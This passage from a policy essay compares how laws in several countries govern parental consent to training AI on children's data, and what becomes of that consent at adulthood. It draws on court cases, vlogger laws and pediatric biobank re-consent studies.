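The law here has no general basis like legitimate interests, so the gap is much smaller than in European law. A company that wants to train on a child's private chats will normally need someone's consent. It has more freedom to use information that is already public, within reasonable limits.

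In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Under the draft and the 2021 law together, a guardian would have to consent specifically to training on the chats of a child under 14. The American rule requires no such specific consent when a company trains its own model.

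### Australia's draft code

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), released a draft Children's Online Privacy Code on 31 March 2026. The OAIC must register the final Code by 10 December 2026, but the Code may take effect later, according to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *OAIC consults on new Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026).

The OAIC's draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) covers services that children are likely to use and services about children, such as internet-connected baby monitors. By default, a company could collect and use only the information about a child that is strictly necessary to provide the service. The OAIC's accompanying *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) says that improving the service does not count as strictly necessary. A setting that allows AI training on a child's data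 would therefore almost certainly have to be off by default.

Where a company needs consent, a parent gives it for a child under 15, and older children give their own. The conditions are much stricter than in the American rule:

- Consent lasts no more than 12 months, after which the company has to ask again.
- A company cannot bundle several uses into one request, or refuse the service to someone who declines an unnecessary use.
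- Pre-ticked boxes and continued use of a service do not count as consent.
- A request for "undefined future purposes" is too broad.

Parents accept CuboAi's training clause for European users by using the app, and the clause has no end date. It would fail several of these tests.

A company might still be able to avoid asking for formal consent. The draft requires consent when a company collects sensitive information or uses information for a purpose other than the original one. A manufacturer could try to avoid this requirement by naming training as one of its purposes from the start. The OAIC explains that when a child turns on an optional setting, the company can collect ordinary information without also going through the consent procedure. The collection would still have to be consistent with the child's best interests, but the OAIC adds that a company's commercial interests may be compatible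 with these.

The draft gives children under 15 a smaller say than the National Commission recommended for research in 1977. If a child turns on certain features herself, the company must obtain her assent before it contacts a parent. If a parent has already consented through parental controls, the company only has to inform her. The notice must mention her right to withdraw the consent, but another section gives that right to the person who consented, so it is unclear whether a fourteen-year-old could withdraw consent her father gave. Children in the consultation asked for more involvement, but only 337 children, parents and carers filled in worksheets, so this is weak evidence of what Australian children in general want.

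The draft also lets a child have a company destroy the information it holds about her, with exceptions such as for legal proceedings. A parent can make the request for a child under 15. But Australia's Privacy Act defines a child as someone under 18, so on a literal reading Hanna would lose this right on her 18th birthday, the day she decides to use it.

### A fourteen-year-old's chats

The age limits differ so much that Hanna's chatbot conversations at fourteen would need a different person's consent in different countries.

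| Place | Age from which the child decides | Whose consent a chatbot company needs for its own training |
|---|---|---|
| United States (COPPA) | Not applicable from 13 | Nobody's |
| Germany | 16 | Her father's, if the company relies on consent |
| Sweden | 13 | Hers, if the company relies on consent |
| China | 14 | Hers |
| Australia (draft) | 15 | Her father's, where the draft requires consent |

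American teenagers have the least protection of this kind, though some state laws fill part of the gap. In California, businesses may not sell the data of 13- to 15-year-olds unless the teenagers themselves agree, but a company that trains its own model on the data is not selling it. A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would extend federal protection to teenagers. *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), published by the compliance company Clym, reports that Congress was still debating the bill in August 2026.

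OpenAI's parental controls give American parents a choice that COPPA does not require for teenagers. Hanna's father can switch off training on her chats, but he cannot allow it only for certain purposes or models. OpenAI could also change the setting without violating COPPA.

The same controls would fit awkwardly with Sweden's consent rules, because they leave the decision to Hanna's father even though, at fourteen, only she could give valid consent.

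## What happens to a parent's consent when the child grows up

Suppose Hanna's parents acted within their authority, both when they accepted the camera's terms and when her father left chatbot training switched on. At eighteen she takes over decisions about her own data, and the law needs a rule for those her parents already made.

Four rules are plausible for when the child becomes an adult. The parents' consent could lapse automatically. It could continue until she withdraws it. It could need ratification, which means that it lasts only if she confirms it. Or she could be allowed to disaffirm it, which in contract law means cancelling a childhood agreement as if it had never existed.

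| Rule | If Hanna never responds | If Hanna says no |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse at 18 | The developer must stop using her data on her birthday | The same, and earlier use stays lawful |
| Continuation until withdrawal | The developer may carry on | The developer must stop, and earlier use stays lawful |
| Ratification | The developer may carry on for a set period while it waits for an answer, then must stop | The developer must stop at once, and earlier use stays lawful |
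| Disaffirmance | The consent becomes final after a reasonable time | The consent falls away from the start, so earlier use loses its basis too |

The developer has different obligations under each rule. Under lapse, the camera company must know when each child turns 18 and be able to find her clips. Under ratification, it also needs a way to contact her, which it may not have because the account and email address belong to her parents. Under continuation, it needs a withdrawal procedure that works for someone who never opened the account. Disaffirmance is the hardest to plan for, because a company that trained a model on a newborn's clips in 2026 could not be sure it had the right to do so until at least 2044.

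### The European rule

EU law follows the second rule, under which consent continues until it is withdrawn. The GDPR has no article on this, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed it in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A child who reaches the age of digital consent can confirm, modify or withdraw what her parent agreed to. If she does nothing, the parent's consent remains valid. The EDPB added that the company must tell her she can withdraw, but did not specify when or how.

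For a chatbot, the change therefore comes at 13 in Sweden and 16 in Germany, before Hanna is an adult. For the camera, the timing is less clear, because the passage comes from the EDPB's discussion of online services offered directly to children. Hanna could presumably withdraw consent for the camera once she was mature enough to understand it, and certainly at 18.

CIPL's *GDPR Implementation in Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018), a white paper from a think tank with corporate members, had recommended this outcome, in which a parent's consent stays valid when the child reaches the age of digital consent. The EDPB may still revise its view. In January 2026 it announced new guidelines on children's data, according to CADE's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data* (2026).

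The GDPR sets no time limit on consent, but regardless of the child's age, the EDPB considers consent invalid once the use of the data has changed considerably, and the company must then ask again. Such a change seems quite likely over eighteen years. For example, parents' consent to training a breathing detector does not cover training a model that generates videos of babies. If the company makes such a change after Hanna turns 18, it has to ask her instead of her parents.

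### Withdrawal, erasure and objection

Hanna may have three separate rights under the GDPR: to withdraw permission, to have stored data erased, and to object to uses that never depended on permission.

Article 7(3) gives Hanna the right to withdraw consent. The company may not charge her for withdrawing or give her a worse service afterwards. Withdrawing must also be as easy as consenting. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that breaks this rule by letting customers agree to marketing with one click but making them phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw. If Hanna's parents consented with a tap in an app, the camera company could not require her to withdraw by letter.

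Past training stays lawful, but the company cannot quietly switch its legal basis to legitimate interests and keep using the data. The EDPB found no exemption for scientific research, so a hospital that relied on consent would also have to stop.

Under Article 17, a company that loses consent must normally delete the data as well, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Hanna can also demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data or used them unlawfully. The unlawful use ground matters if her parents had no authority to consent.

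One ground for erasure, Article 17(1)(f), covers data that a company collected in connection with offering an online service directly to a child. Hanna would not have to show that anyone had misused her chats. The wording does not mention the company's legal basis, so it might help her even if the chatbot company never relied on consent. The company could reply that the cross-reference to Article 8 limits the ground to cases of consent. The ground probably does not help with the camera, which was sold to her parents.

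Under Recital 65 of the GDPR, the right to erasure is especially relevant to someone who consented as a child without fully understanding the risks. That person should be able to use the right "notwithstanding the fact that he or she is no longer a child". Recitals set out the purpose of an EU law and guide its interpretation, but do not create rights themselves.

Read literally, the recital covers Hanna if she agreed to something at fourteen, but not if her parents agreed for her. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies a British version of the GDPR with the same recital, reads the right more broadly. It says that the person who asks for erasure need not be the person who consented, and that a company should usually accept a grown child's request without involving the parent. The ICO also expects erasure requests to succeed more often when the data come from childhood.

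Companies can refuse erasure on several grounds, including freedom of expression, legal claims and public health. They can also refuse if deletion would make research impossible or seriously impair it. A hospital could rarely use this research exception against one former patient, since a study of 1.6 million people does not depend on her record. It might have a better case if a hundred thousand patients requested erasure at once.

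The company has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. It must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Hanna may have trouble proving that the data are hers, because the camera account is in a parent's name and at eighteen she no longer looks like the baby in the clips. The ICO considers demanding identity documents for erasure usually disproportionate if the company did not ask for them at the start, but a company needs some assurance that it is not deleting another family's videos.

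Hanna must give reasons to object under Article 21, and hers would be fairly good, since she was a child and nobody asked her. While the company considers whether its own grounds outweigh hers, she can have it restrict the data, which means it may store the data but generally not train on it. If her objection succeeds, she can have the data erased.

All of this applies to the files. Whether erasure also applies to a model's weights is harder to determine, because that depends partly on what the weights contain.

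### What American law leaves to the grown child

Under COPPA, Hanna's father could have had the storybook app delete her recordings when she was nine. At eighteen she cannot make the same request herself, because the law gives its rights only to parents of children under 13. The limit on how long operators may keep recordings protects her even if no one asks, but it does not let her decide whether they are deleted.

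The *Children's privacy code*, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in October 2026, says companies should let children as well as their parents withdraw consent at any time, and should give children practical ways to delete their information. The code is guidance on how an existing privacy law applies to children.

Some American states fill part of the gap with general deletion rights. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites California's law, which lets people ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. That fits Hanna's chats better than clips her parents recorded. Hutson and colleagues also point out that lawmakers wrote such rights with databases in mind, where deleting means removing a record.

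Contract law offers an older remedy. In most American states, minors can disaffirm contracts they have made, with exceptions such as contracts for necessities. They can do so before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If they wait too long, or act as though the contract were binding, courts treat them as having ratified it.

Hanna could perhaps disaffirm chatbot terms that she accepted herself at fourteen, including any licence to train on what she typed, though a court would be unlikely to let her keep the account on the same terms. She cannot disaffirm the camera contract, even though the clips are of her, because her parents made it for themselves and she was never a party to it.

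In Europe, too, cancelling a contract would not determine whether a parent's consent still stands. The GDPR does not affect national rules on children's contracts, and the EDPB treats consent to data use as a separate legal question.

### *Shields v. Gross*

In 1983, New York's highest court decided whether a child could disaffirm a consent that her parent had given. The case concerned Brooke Shields, who had worked as a child model. In 1975, when she was ten, the photographer Garry Gross took nude photographs of her for a Playboy Press publication. The fee was $450, and her mother signed two consents that let him use the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever".

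In 1980 Shields learned that a French magazine had printed several of the photographs. She tried to buy the negatives, and sued Gross the next year to stop further use. The trial court found the consents valid and unlimited, and barred Gross only from using the pictures in pornographic publications, a restriction he had accepted. An appeals court barred all use for advertising or trade. The highest court struck out that wider ban by four votes to three.

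Judge Simons, writing for the majority, acknowledged that under the common law (the rules judges have built up through their decisions), a minor could disaffirm her own consent or consent someone else had given for her. But the right to sue over commercial use of a person's picture came from a New York statute, which also accepted a parent's written consent as a defence. The majority concluded that the legislature had thereby taken away the child's power to disaffirm, even though the statute did not mention it.

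Simons also argued that an industry that relies on child models needs certainty, and that it was reasonable to trust parents to judge what was best for their child. Shields complained that the photographs embarrassed her because they were "not me now", but the majority did not think this could undo a valid consent.

Judge Jasen, in dissent, put the protection of children above trade. He stressed that Shields, by then 17, wanted to disaffirm her mother's consent only for future uses and was not trying to take back what Gross had already earned.

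Jasen's distinction resolves much of the majority's worry about certainty. A photographer who knows that permission may end when a child model grows up can set his fee accordingly, but he cannot plan in the same way for a claim that every earlier sale was wrongful. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a photographer can stop selling prints and still have the rest of his business, while a developer may have a single AI model in which thousands of children's data are mixed.

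The case also shows that a person's view of her childhood can change more than once. According to *Shields v. Gross*, a University of Oregon course page with extracts from the decision, Shields had earlier used the photographs in a book about herself, after her mother got Gross's permission. If asked then, she would have given a different answer from the one she gave in court.

The majority said that parents who want to limit publicity should limit their consent. The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, soon held in *Dzurenko v. Jordache, Inc* (1983) that using a picture beyond any limit in the consent, whether of time, form or forum, counts as use without consent. The plaintiff in that case had added the limit to the form herself after the photographs were taken. A mother could therefore write "until she is 18" on a model release, but Hanna's parents had no way to add a limit to the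 camera company's terms.

*Mother Knows Best* (Jefferson, 1984) criticised the result and suggested changing the legislation to protect the child. But in 2005 a New York state court still treated a parent's written consent as binding on the child.

The ruling does not directly decide Hanna's case. The New York statute covers the use of a name or picture for advertising or trade, and training a sleep detector on her clips probably would not count. But a company might cite the ruling to argue that a parent's consent under COPPA binds the child for good, because COPPA also prescribes how to get that consent. The argument is weak, because COPPA lets parents stop further use of the data later. It would be odd if Hanna's father could revoke his consent when she was nine, but nobody could revoke it once she grew up.

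### When parents publish their children's lives

More recent state laws give grown children some control over what their parents published. They cover family vloggers, parents who earn money from videos of their home life. Utah passed its law after Ruby Franke, a mother of six who gave parenting advice to millions on YouTube, was convicted of child abuse. Her former husband, Kevin Franke, supported the bill and told lawmakers, "Children cannot give informed consent to be filmed on social media, period" (Schoenbaum, 2025, *Utah adds protections for child influencers*, Associated Press).

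Under the Utah Legislature's *Child Actor Regulations* (2025), a person aged 18 or over can request that a video be deleted or edited. The request goes through the social media company, which has three business days to pass it to the creator. The creator then has ten business days to delete or edit the video, or to refuse and give a reason. This is less than Schoenbaum described, which was a path for adults to scrub such content from all platforms.

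A person whose request fails can sue. The court weighs the emotional harm or substantial embarrassment to that person against the creator's interests and the public interest in the video. The harm must be what a reasonable person in the same position would feel. Shields might have met that test, but an adult who simply dislikes having been filmed might not.

The Utah Legislature also limited this right to children who appeared in at least 30 percent of the creator's content in a year when the creator earned $150,000 or more. It excluded children who had someone other than the creator to negotiate an employment agreement for them, presumably because lawmakers thought this protected them enough.

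Minnesota's *Compensation for Internet Content Creation* is much stronger. The person who posted the content, or whoever controls the account, must delete it at the request of a child aged 13 or older, or of an adult who was under 18 when the content used their likeness. The statute has no balancing test and requires no proof of embarrassment.

It is less clear whether the Minnesota law covers videos that earn no money, such as an ordinary birthday video. The deletion clause refers to any content with a child's likeness, but the rest of the section concerns videos that earn money. Star Tribune's *New Minnesota law regulates role of minors in social media content* also describes the right as covering monetised content.

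Good Morning America's *Utah joins California, Illinois in establishing safeguards for child influencers* (2025) groups these two laws with others in California and Illinois, but the latter mainly protect the children's earnings. LegiPlex's *Child Actor Regulations* (2025) lists similar bills in Georgia, New Jersey, Montana, Virginia and Arkansas.

These laws help little once a video has reached a training set. In Utah the request goes to the parent who made the video, and Minnesota's section affects only the creator and the child. Neither law requires an AI developer that copied the video years earlier to delete its copy. Both laws do depart from the idea behind *Shields*, that a parent's decision to publish should bind the child permanently. In Minnesota the child's wish is enough, while in Utah a judge decides whether it outweighs the parent's interest.

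### South Korea's eraser service

South Korea's privacy regulator launched a pilot called the Eraser Service in April 2023 to help young people delete posts they made when they were younger, according to the blogger Dissent's unofficial translation of the launch announcement in *New Eraser Service Empowers Children and Adolescents* (2023).

The service received about 10,000 applications in 2023. People aged 15 or under made 34.3 percent of them, those aged 16 to 18 made 34.8 percent, and adults aged 19 to 24 made 30.9 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *10,000 Requests to Delete My 'Heukyeoksa' Posts* ("heukyeoksa" is Korean for an embarrassing past). Many requests concerned videos on YouTube and TikTok.

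By May 2024 the regulator had received 17,148 applications and processed 16,518 of them, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea* (2024). The regulator had also raised the age limit for applicants from 24 to 30. According to Asia Business Daily, the wider age limits made about 3 million more people eligible, so well under 1 percent of eligible people had applied.

Nearly a third of the first year's applicants were adults, which is decent evidence that some people come to regret what they put online as children. But the service covers only posts applicants made themselves, so the figure isn't evidence about parents' decisions. In 2022, Asia Business Daily reported a government plan to extend deletion to videos posted by parents, with a new law by 2024. But DataGuidance's account from May 2024 still describes a service for young people's own posts.

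Either side of the argument about silence can cite the low uptake, because the figures don't show the reason for it. Most young Koreans may not mind their old posts, or they may have forgotten them or never heard of the service.

### Should consent lapse at 18?

The argument that a parent's consent lapses when the child turns eighteen is that parents decide for a small child because the child can't, and that reason no longer applies to an adult. If the camera company starts a new training run on Hanna's clips when she is nineteen, it is relying on consent from her parents, who no longer have any authority over her.

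One objection to the view that a parent's consent lapses when the child turns eighteen is that many parental decisions outlast childhood. Nobody has to reconfirm a vaccination or a first name as an adult. But a vaccination is over once it has been given, and Hanna can change her name if she dislikes it. A new training run uses her data again, and someone has to be entitled to permit that. The objection is stronger for models that the company finished training while she was a child, but the lapse of consent wouldn't affect those models anyway.

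Lapse doesn't affect earlier training, which is also a weakness. A company that knows its permission will end on a certain date has a reason to train on everything before then, so by the time Hanna turns eighteen, it may no longer need the clips that the rule protects. Only disaffirmance would apply to the earlier training, but it would make a developer that had followed every rule a wrongdoer in retrospect. That seems fair if the parents exceeded their authority or the company misled them, but too harsh if they made a reasonable decision that their daughter happens to dislike.

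The GDPR discourages companies from keeping personal data just to be able to answer possible requests, but a company doesn't need to know who a child is to let consent lapse on her eighteenth birthday. It needs only a date on which to stop using the clips or, preferably, delete them. It needs Hanna's address only if it wants to ask her to continue. The EU's rule requires the company to keep more data, because it has to find her to tell her that she can withdraw.

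In the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of its guidelines, silence and inactivity do not count as consent. Yet under the guidelines, a parent's consent remains valid if the young person says nothing after growing up. The two positions are consistent, since the parent did consent. A company therefore cannot treat an adult's failure to answer a message as permission to start using her data, but it can keep using data under a parent's earlier consent even if the child, now an adult, never received a message.

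Under contract law, silence after eighteen can also count as agreement, but with better reason. A man who bought a car at seventeen and still drives it at nineteen knows about the contract because he made it. Hanna was in a cot when her parents accepted the camera's terms, so her silence isn't evidence of what she wants until someone tells her about them.

Mistaking her silence for agreement is also worse than mistaking it for refusal. If the company wrongly assumes she refuses, it loses one child's clips, and she can still say yes later. Wrongly assuming she agrees is much harder to undo, because the company may train another model on her data. For recognisable footage and private chats that a company uses for its own products, silence should therefore count as a no, and consent should lapse at 18.

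The same argument is weaker for hospital records. Most people don't answer letters from institutions, so if silence meant refusal, a children's hospital could lose the use of most former patients' records in future research. Those who did reply would probably differ from the rest in health, income and how often they had moved. The next generation of sick children would be worse off because the models would be worse, while each former patient would gain little from having their records left out if the records carried no names and stayed under the hospital's control.

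For such records, the better rule is that a parent's consent continues until the grown child withdraws it, provided the hospital seriously tries to tell people about the use and makes it easy to refuse. Biobanks, which store tissue and blood samples for research, have tried both opt-in and opt-out consent with former child donors. Under either design, a letter that comes back undelivered should not count as an answer, because it shows only that the person has moved.

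## How pediatric biobanks ask again at adulthood

Pediatric biobanks keep children's blood, tissue and DNA for years, often for projects nobody has planned yet. Suppose Hanna had leukaemia at four, and her parents let the hospital keep the blood and bone marrow left over from her tests. When she turns 18, the hospital still has the samples. They are labelled with a code instead of her name, but the hospital keeps the key that links the code to her, because a sample is much more useful to researchers who can find out what happened to the patient.

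At eighteen, people whose parents enrolled them in a biobank can decide for themselves what happens to their stored samples, provided they know the samples exist. Researchers call asking them for consent at this point "re-consent". Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016), in *When Children Become Adults*, object to the word because the participants never consented as children.

### Four policies for a grown donor

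Giesbertz and colleagues describe four policies a biobank could adopt. The policies differ in whether the biobank contacts the donor and how it interprets her silence.

| Policy | Does the biobank contact her? | If she doesn't answer or nobody can find her |
|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | No, but she can withdraw if she asks | Research continues |
| Thick opt-out | Yes, to tell her that she can withdraw | Research continues |
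| Best-effort opt-in | Yes, to ask for her consent | Research continues |
| Strict opt-in | Yes, to ask for her consent | The biobank destroys her samples and data |

A thin opt-out takes the biobank almost no effort, but Hanna cannot withdraw from a collection she has never heard of. Her parents might tell her about it, though Giesbertz and colleagues think the biobank cannot leave that to them, because it is the one using her samples. They would allow a thin opt-out only when the research is very valuable, contact is not feasible, and an independent ethics committee agrees.

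A strict opt-in protects donors who object, but it also removes everyone who doesn't mind and never replies. Giesbertz and colleagues consider that disproportionate for most tissue research. They would reserve opt-in for riskier collections, such as those with a lot of identifiable genetic data, and for work that may offend a donor's values or serves commercial interests. By those criteria, a camera company's store of recognisable baby videos would require an opt-in.

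Best-effort opt-in leads to the same result as a thick opt-out, though it sounds more respectful. Research continues whether Hanna signs the form or throws it away, so the biobank is not really asking for her permission. Giesbertz and colleagues call best-effort opt-in confusing and recommend the thick opt-out as the default, on three conditions. The biobank must make her aware that she is in the collection, give her enough information about the research, and give her a real chance to object, and act on any objection. They do not say how hard the biobank must try to find her.

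Actual biobanks span the whole range. The Norwegian cohort MoBa, which includes about 114,500 children, comes close to a thick opt-out. According to *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, its members receive a letter at 18 that explains their rights and how to withdraw. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) describes several American policies. Boston Children's Hospital asks every patient again at 18 and allows no new research on the samples of those it cannot reach. BioVU, Vanderbilt University's biobank, decided to keep children's samples indefinitely unless a guardian, or the patient at 18, withdraws them.

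Many biobanks have not asked donors to renew their consent. Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida (2025), in *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan*, surveyed 41 biobanks, of which 21 replied. Although 71 percent of the respondents thought re-consent was necessary, only three of the twelve that held children's samples had sought it, always face to face and in writing.

### Is there a duty to ask?

Most guidelines favour asking participants for their own consent when they reach adulthood. *Assent, parental consent and reconsent for health research in Africa* cites two sets of international research guidelines, CIOMS and ICH-GCP, which call for this once a child in a continuing study reaches legal age. South African and Algerian guidelines tell researchers to approach participants around their 18th birthday, though this may be unnecessary if the study no longer has contact with them. *Paediatric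 biobanking for health* describes it as generally accepted that biobanks cannot keep using stored samples without contacting the donor, who is now an adult.

Not all guidance requires biobanks to ask for consent again at adulthood. In its best practices for handling samples, the US National Cancer Institute says only that studies using identifiable samples from children "should consider the need" for consent at legal age, and suggests that ethics boards may be best placed to decide.

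The argument for a duty to ask again starts from Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future. Hanna's parents could not exercise her right to decide about research, but they could preserve it. A stored sample leaves the decision open for her, but in practice only if someone tells her the sample exists. She may object to particular kinds of study. Genetic research may also produce results about her health, and she should be the one to choose whether to hear them.

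In 2018, the bioethicist Benjamin Berkman and his colleagues rejected the near-consensus on asking donors again at adulthood. According to Relias Media's *Does Use of Biospecimens From Children Require Reconsent When They Are Adults?*, they argued that the parents' original permission is enough for most studies, even after the donor turns 18. Parents already make lasting decisions of this kind, such as donating the stem cells in a newborn's umbilical cord or deciding what happens to money meant for their children. Berkman added that researchers should make every effort to tell parents at the start that later studies may use the samples.

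The comparison with cord blood is only partly convincing. A family that donates cord blood to treat a patient gives it away once, and the recipient learns little about the donor. Hanna's marrow stays linked to her records, and each new study can produce new information about her. Berkman could answer that her parents agreed to all those studies in advance, but the dispute is about whether a parent's authority covers studies that begin after the child is an adult.

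Kasperbauer and Halverson report another argument from Berkman and colleagues that is harder to answer. If respect for autonomy requires researchers to ask at 18, it may also require them to ask again at several later points, because people's views keep changing. That would burden research heavily, and hardly anyone demands it for adult donors. Still, there is a reason to single out the first adult decision, because Hanna has never decided at all, unlike a woman who donated at thirty and can be expected to remember doing so.

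Brothers and Wilfond (2018) took a middle position in *Research Consent at the Age of Majority*, a reply to Berkman. They called consent at 18 "preferable but not obligatory" because researchers have to balance it against scientific priorities. On this view, a biobank should normally try to ask for consent, which Berkman would not require, but an ethics board may let it continue if the attempt fails.

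Some people may not want the letter. A young woman who has put childhood cancer behind her may be upset to hear from the hospital about her bone marrow. Giesbertz and colleagues take this risk seriously, but point out that other survivors are eager to help, and that a biobank can make the letter less surprising by telling families early on that it will write. The risk of distress seems a better reason to word the letter carefully than to keep the collection secret from the people whose samples it holds.

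### Waivers in the United States

American rules depend on whether researchers can readily tell whose sample they have. If they can, continued analysis still counts as research on a person. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees federally funded studies, says in its guidance that parental permission and a child's assent are "not equivalent to legally effective informed consent for the now-adult subject", so researchers need the subject's own consent unless the ethics board waives it. If they cannot readily identify the subject, the federal rules generally require no consent from anyone.

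The board can grant a waiver only if it finds that the research carries no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare, and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. If the samples are identifiable, it must also find that the research could not practicably use unidentifiable ones. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants more information afterwards. Kasperbauer and Halverson say it is unclear what counts as impracticable, so one board may excuse a biobank from searching for donors while another requires it to search.

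In 2015 federal officials proposed much stricter rules. Biobanks would have had to obtain new consent from donors who had reached adulthood, even for samples without names, and destroy the samples of those who did not give it. Officials dropped these requirements from the final rules, largely because many biobanks have no current addresses for people who donated ten years earlier.

Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking*, proposed that ethics boards grant the waiver at the outset, years before the donor turns 18. They set six conditions:

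1. The child is at least 12 when she donates.
2. She shows that she understands the decision well enough to make it.
3. She and her parents know that the samples may go into unspecified research, including research in which her identity is known.
4. They know that she can opt out at adulthood, and how to do it.
5. The researchers try at least three times to reach her at her last known address once she is an adult.
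6. If they cannot find her, the research continues under the waiver.

The proposal is based on evidence that teenagers can understand this kind of choice. In a study that Kasperbauer and Halverson describe, McGregor and Ott tested how well people aged 12 to 24 could understand and weigh a biobank's consent information. They found no significant difference by age after adjusting for family affluence and health literacy (how well people understand health information).

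A girl of thirteen who understands everything on a consent form may still sign it because her mother wants her to. In studies of consent to genetics research, parents did most of the talking, while teenagers asked about practical details. The girl's values may also change before she is 18. The three attempts at contact are therefore much of what justifies the proposal morally, since they give her a chance to decide without her parents present.

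Hanna was four when she had leukaemia, so no anticipatory waiver would cover her samples. Newborns in camera footage understood even less, so it would be odd to apply a looser standard to them. Hanna was old enough at fourteen, but nobody explained the chatbot's training setting to her, so the waiver's conditions about understanding would not be met in that case either.

### What former donors want

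The evidence closest to Hanna's case comes from interviews with 30 Australians aged 18 to 34 who had survived childhood cancer and whose tissue was still in a biobank. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues report that 70 percent had not known this, which alone is a serious argument against a thin opt-out. Eighteen of the 30 thought the biobank should ask for permission once donors became adults, and Hartsock and colleagues report that all 30 let it keep their samples.

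Thirty people who agreed to an interview about a cancer biobank are unlikely to include many who resent it, so their unanimous yes is weak evidence of how many others would refuse. In larger surveys too, however, people who want a say do not necessarily want to leave. Relias Media's *When child donors grow up, is further consent needed?* describes a telephone survey in which Aaron Goldenberg's team asked 1,186 patients at five American medical centres to imagine that a biobank had stored their blood since infancy. Goldenberg concluded that people cared about control over the sample and did not want to stop the research. Kasperbauer and Halverson report that 54 percent opposed a requirement to ask again, and that 26 percent objected to continued use if the biobank tried to reach the donor and failed.

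Many young people seem to want to be asked again. In a survey of teenagers in British Columbia, 50 percent of those at a clinic and 55 percent of those at school considered it important that a biobank contact them before reusing their samples. Among their parents, the figure was just over 60 percent in both groups. *Biobanking and consenting to research* reports that 78 young people in North East England, about three quarters of the participants, wanted the biobank to contact them again if it had taken samples before they could decide for themselves.

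Teenagers disagree about what a biobank should do with their samples if it cannot reach them later. Roughly half of those in the Canadian survey accepted continued use. In American interviews with 15- to 17-year-olds, also described by Kasperbauer and Halverson, half thought the biobank should throw the samples away. A biobank can respect those who disagree with the thick opt-out by asking teenagers themselves, as one hospital did in eMERGE, an American research network that returned genetic results to patients. Participants aged 13 to 17 could tick a box to say whether the hospital should keep or destroy their samples if it could not find them later. For younger children, it destroyed the samples automatically.

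These surveys concern medical research, mostly by hospitals that had cared for the respondents or people like them. Young adults may not feel as generous towards a company that trained a commercial model on their chats.

### How many people answer

How people respond to a biobank's letter matters more to the biobank than what they say in a survey. The largest set of results comes from ALSPAC, a study that has followed about 14,000 children in the Bristol area of England since before birth. When the children reached 18, researchers posted them packs inviting them to enrol in their own right and to consent to the use of their health records. Mars, Cornish and colleagues (2016) report the replies from 12,385 of them in *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response*.

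A much smaller set comes from a registry of children who had proton radiotherapy, a cancer treatment. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (Hess, Indelicato and colleagues, 2018) reports what happened when the lead hospital, Massachusetts General, tried to get new consent from the 28 participants who had turned 18 by the end of 2016. For comparison, *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* covers people who had joined three lung cancer studies as adults and whom researchers later asked for permission to share their data.

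| Whom the researchers contacted | Number | Agreed | Refused | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALSPAC members at 18 | 12,385 | 24.4% | 3.0% | 72.6% |
| Proton therapy patients at 18 | 28 | 21% | 7% | 71% |
| Adults from the lung cancer studies | 1,833 | 42.3% | 5.3% | 52.4% |

Few people refuse and most don't reply, so what happens to most of the samples depends on the rule for people who don't answer. Under the proton registry's first rule, the hospital made three attempts to get an answer and then removed anyone who had not replied, effective from their 18th birthday. The registry was set up to find out how children fare years after radiation, and it lost 20 of 28 patients this way. The ethics board then changed the rule, and patients who don't reply now stay in.

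ALSPAC used both opt-in and opt-out consent in what was essentially one mailing. For hospital records, Mars and colleagues used only those of the 24 percent who had said yes. For school records, the study told participants it would link their data unless they opted out. Tohidinik, Mumme and Golding (2025), in *The types of school attended by the ALSPAC children from1997 to 2011*, report that the study sent out 13,501 packs and could use the school records of 12,862 people, or 95 percent as many. The two counts cover slightly different groups at different dates, but that cannot explain the gap between 24 and 95 percent.

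Some people who don't reply surely mean no, but others probably just set the form aside. In the lung cancer studies, 98 people refused, while 252 told the interviewers they would send the form back and never did. Some of the 252 may have said so to end the call.

A randomised trial inside ALSPAC gives further reason to think that many people who don't reply are not objectors. Boyd, Tilling and colleagues (2015), in *Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates*, studied 1,950 members who had taken part recently. Of these, 41 percent replied, and 96 percent of those who replied agreed to re-enrol. Among people who had not answered the first mailings, 23 percent replied after the researchers tried to phone them, against 17 percent of those who got another postcard. The phone calls brought in more replies without any detectable change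 in how people decided. If most people who didn't reply were objectors, the extra replies should have included more refusals. The trial left out people who had stopped taking part years earlier, and they may be less willing to re-enrol.

In the same trial, 92 percent of people who replied allowed the use of their health records, but only 84 percent allowed the use of their financial records. A single yes-or-no question about "research" would have hidden that difference. Similarly, a single switch for AI training gives people no way to allow a medical model but refuse an advertising model.

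A strict opt-in would also distort the research. People who replied in the trial were more often female, white and well educated, and less often from poor families. Mars and colleagues found that 2.0 percent of participants who had skipped a questionnaire on self-harm at 16 had been in hospital for it, compared with 1.2 percent of those who had filled it in. All of these people had consented to the use of their records, so the figures don't describe the majority who did not answer the request for consent. But they suggest that a study limited to people who answer letters would underestimate self-harm.

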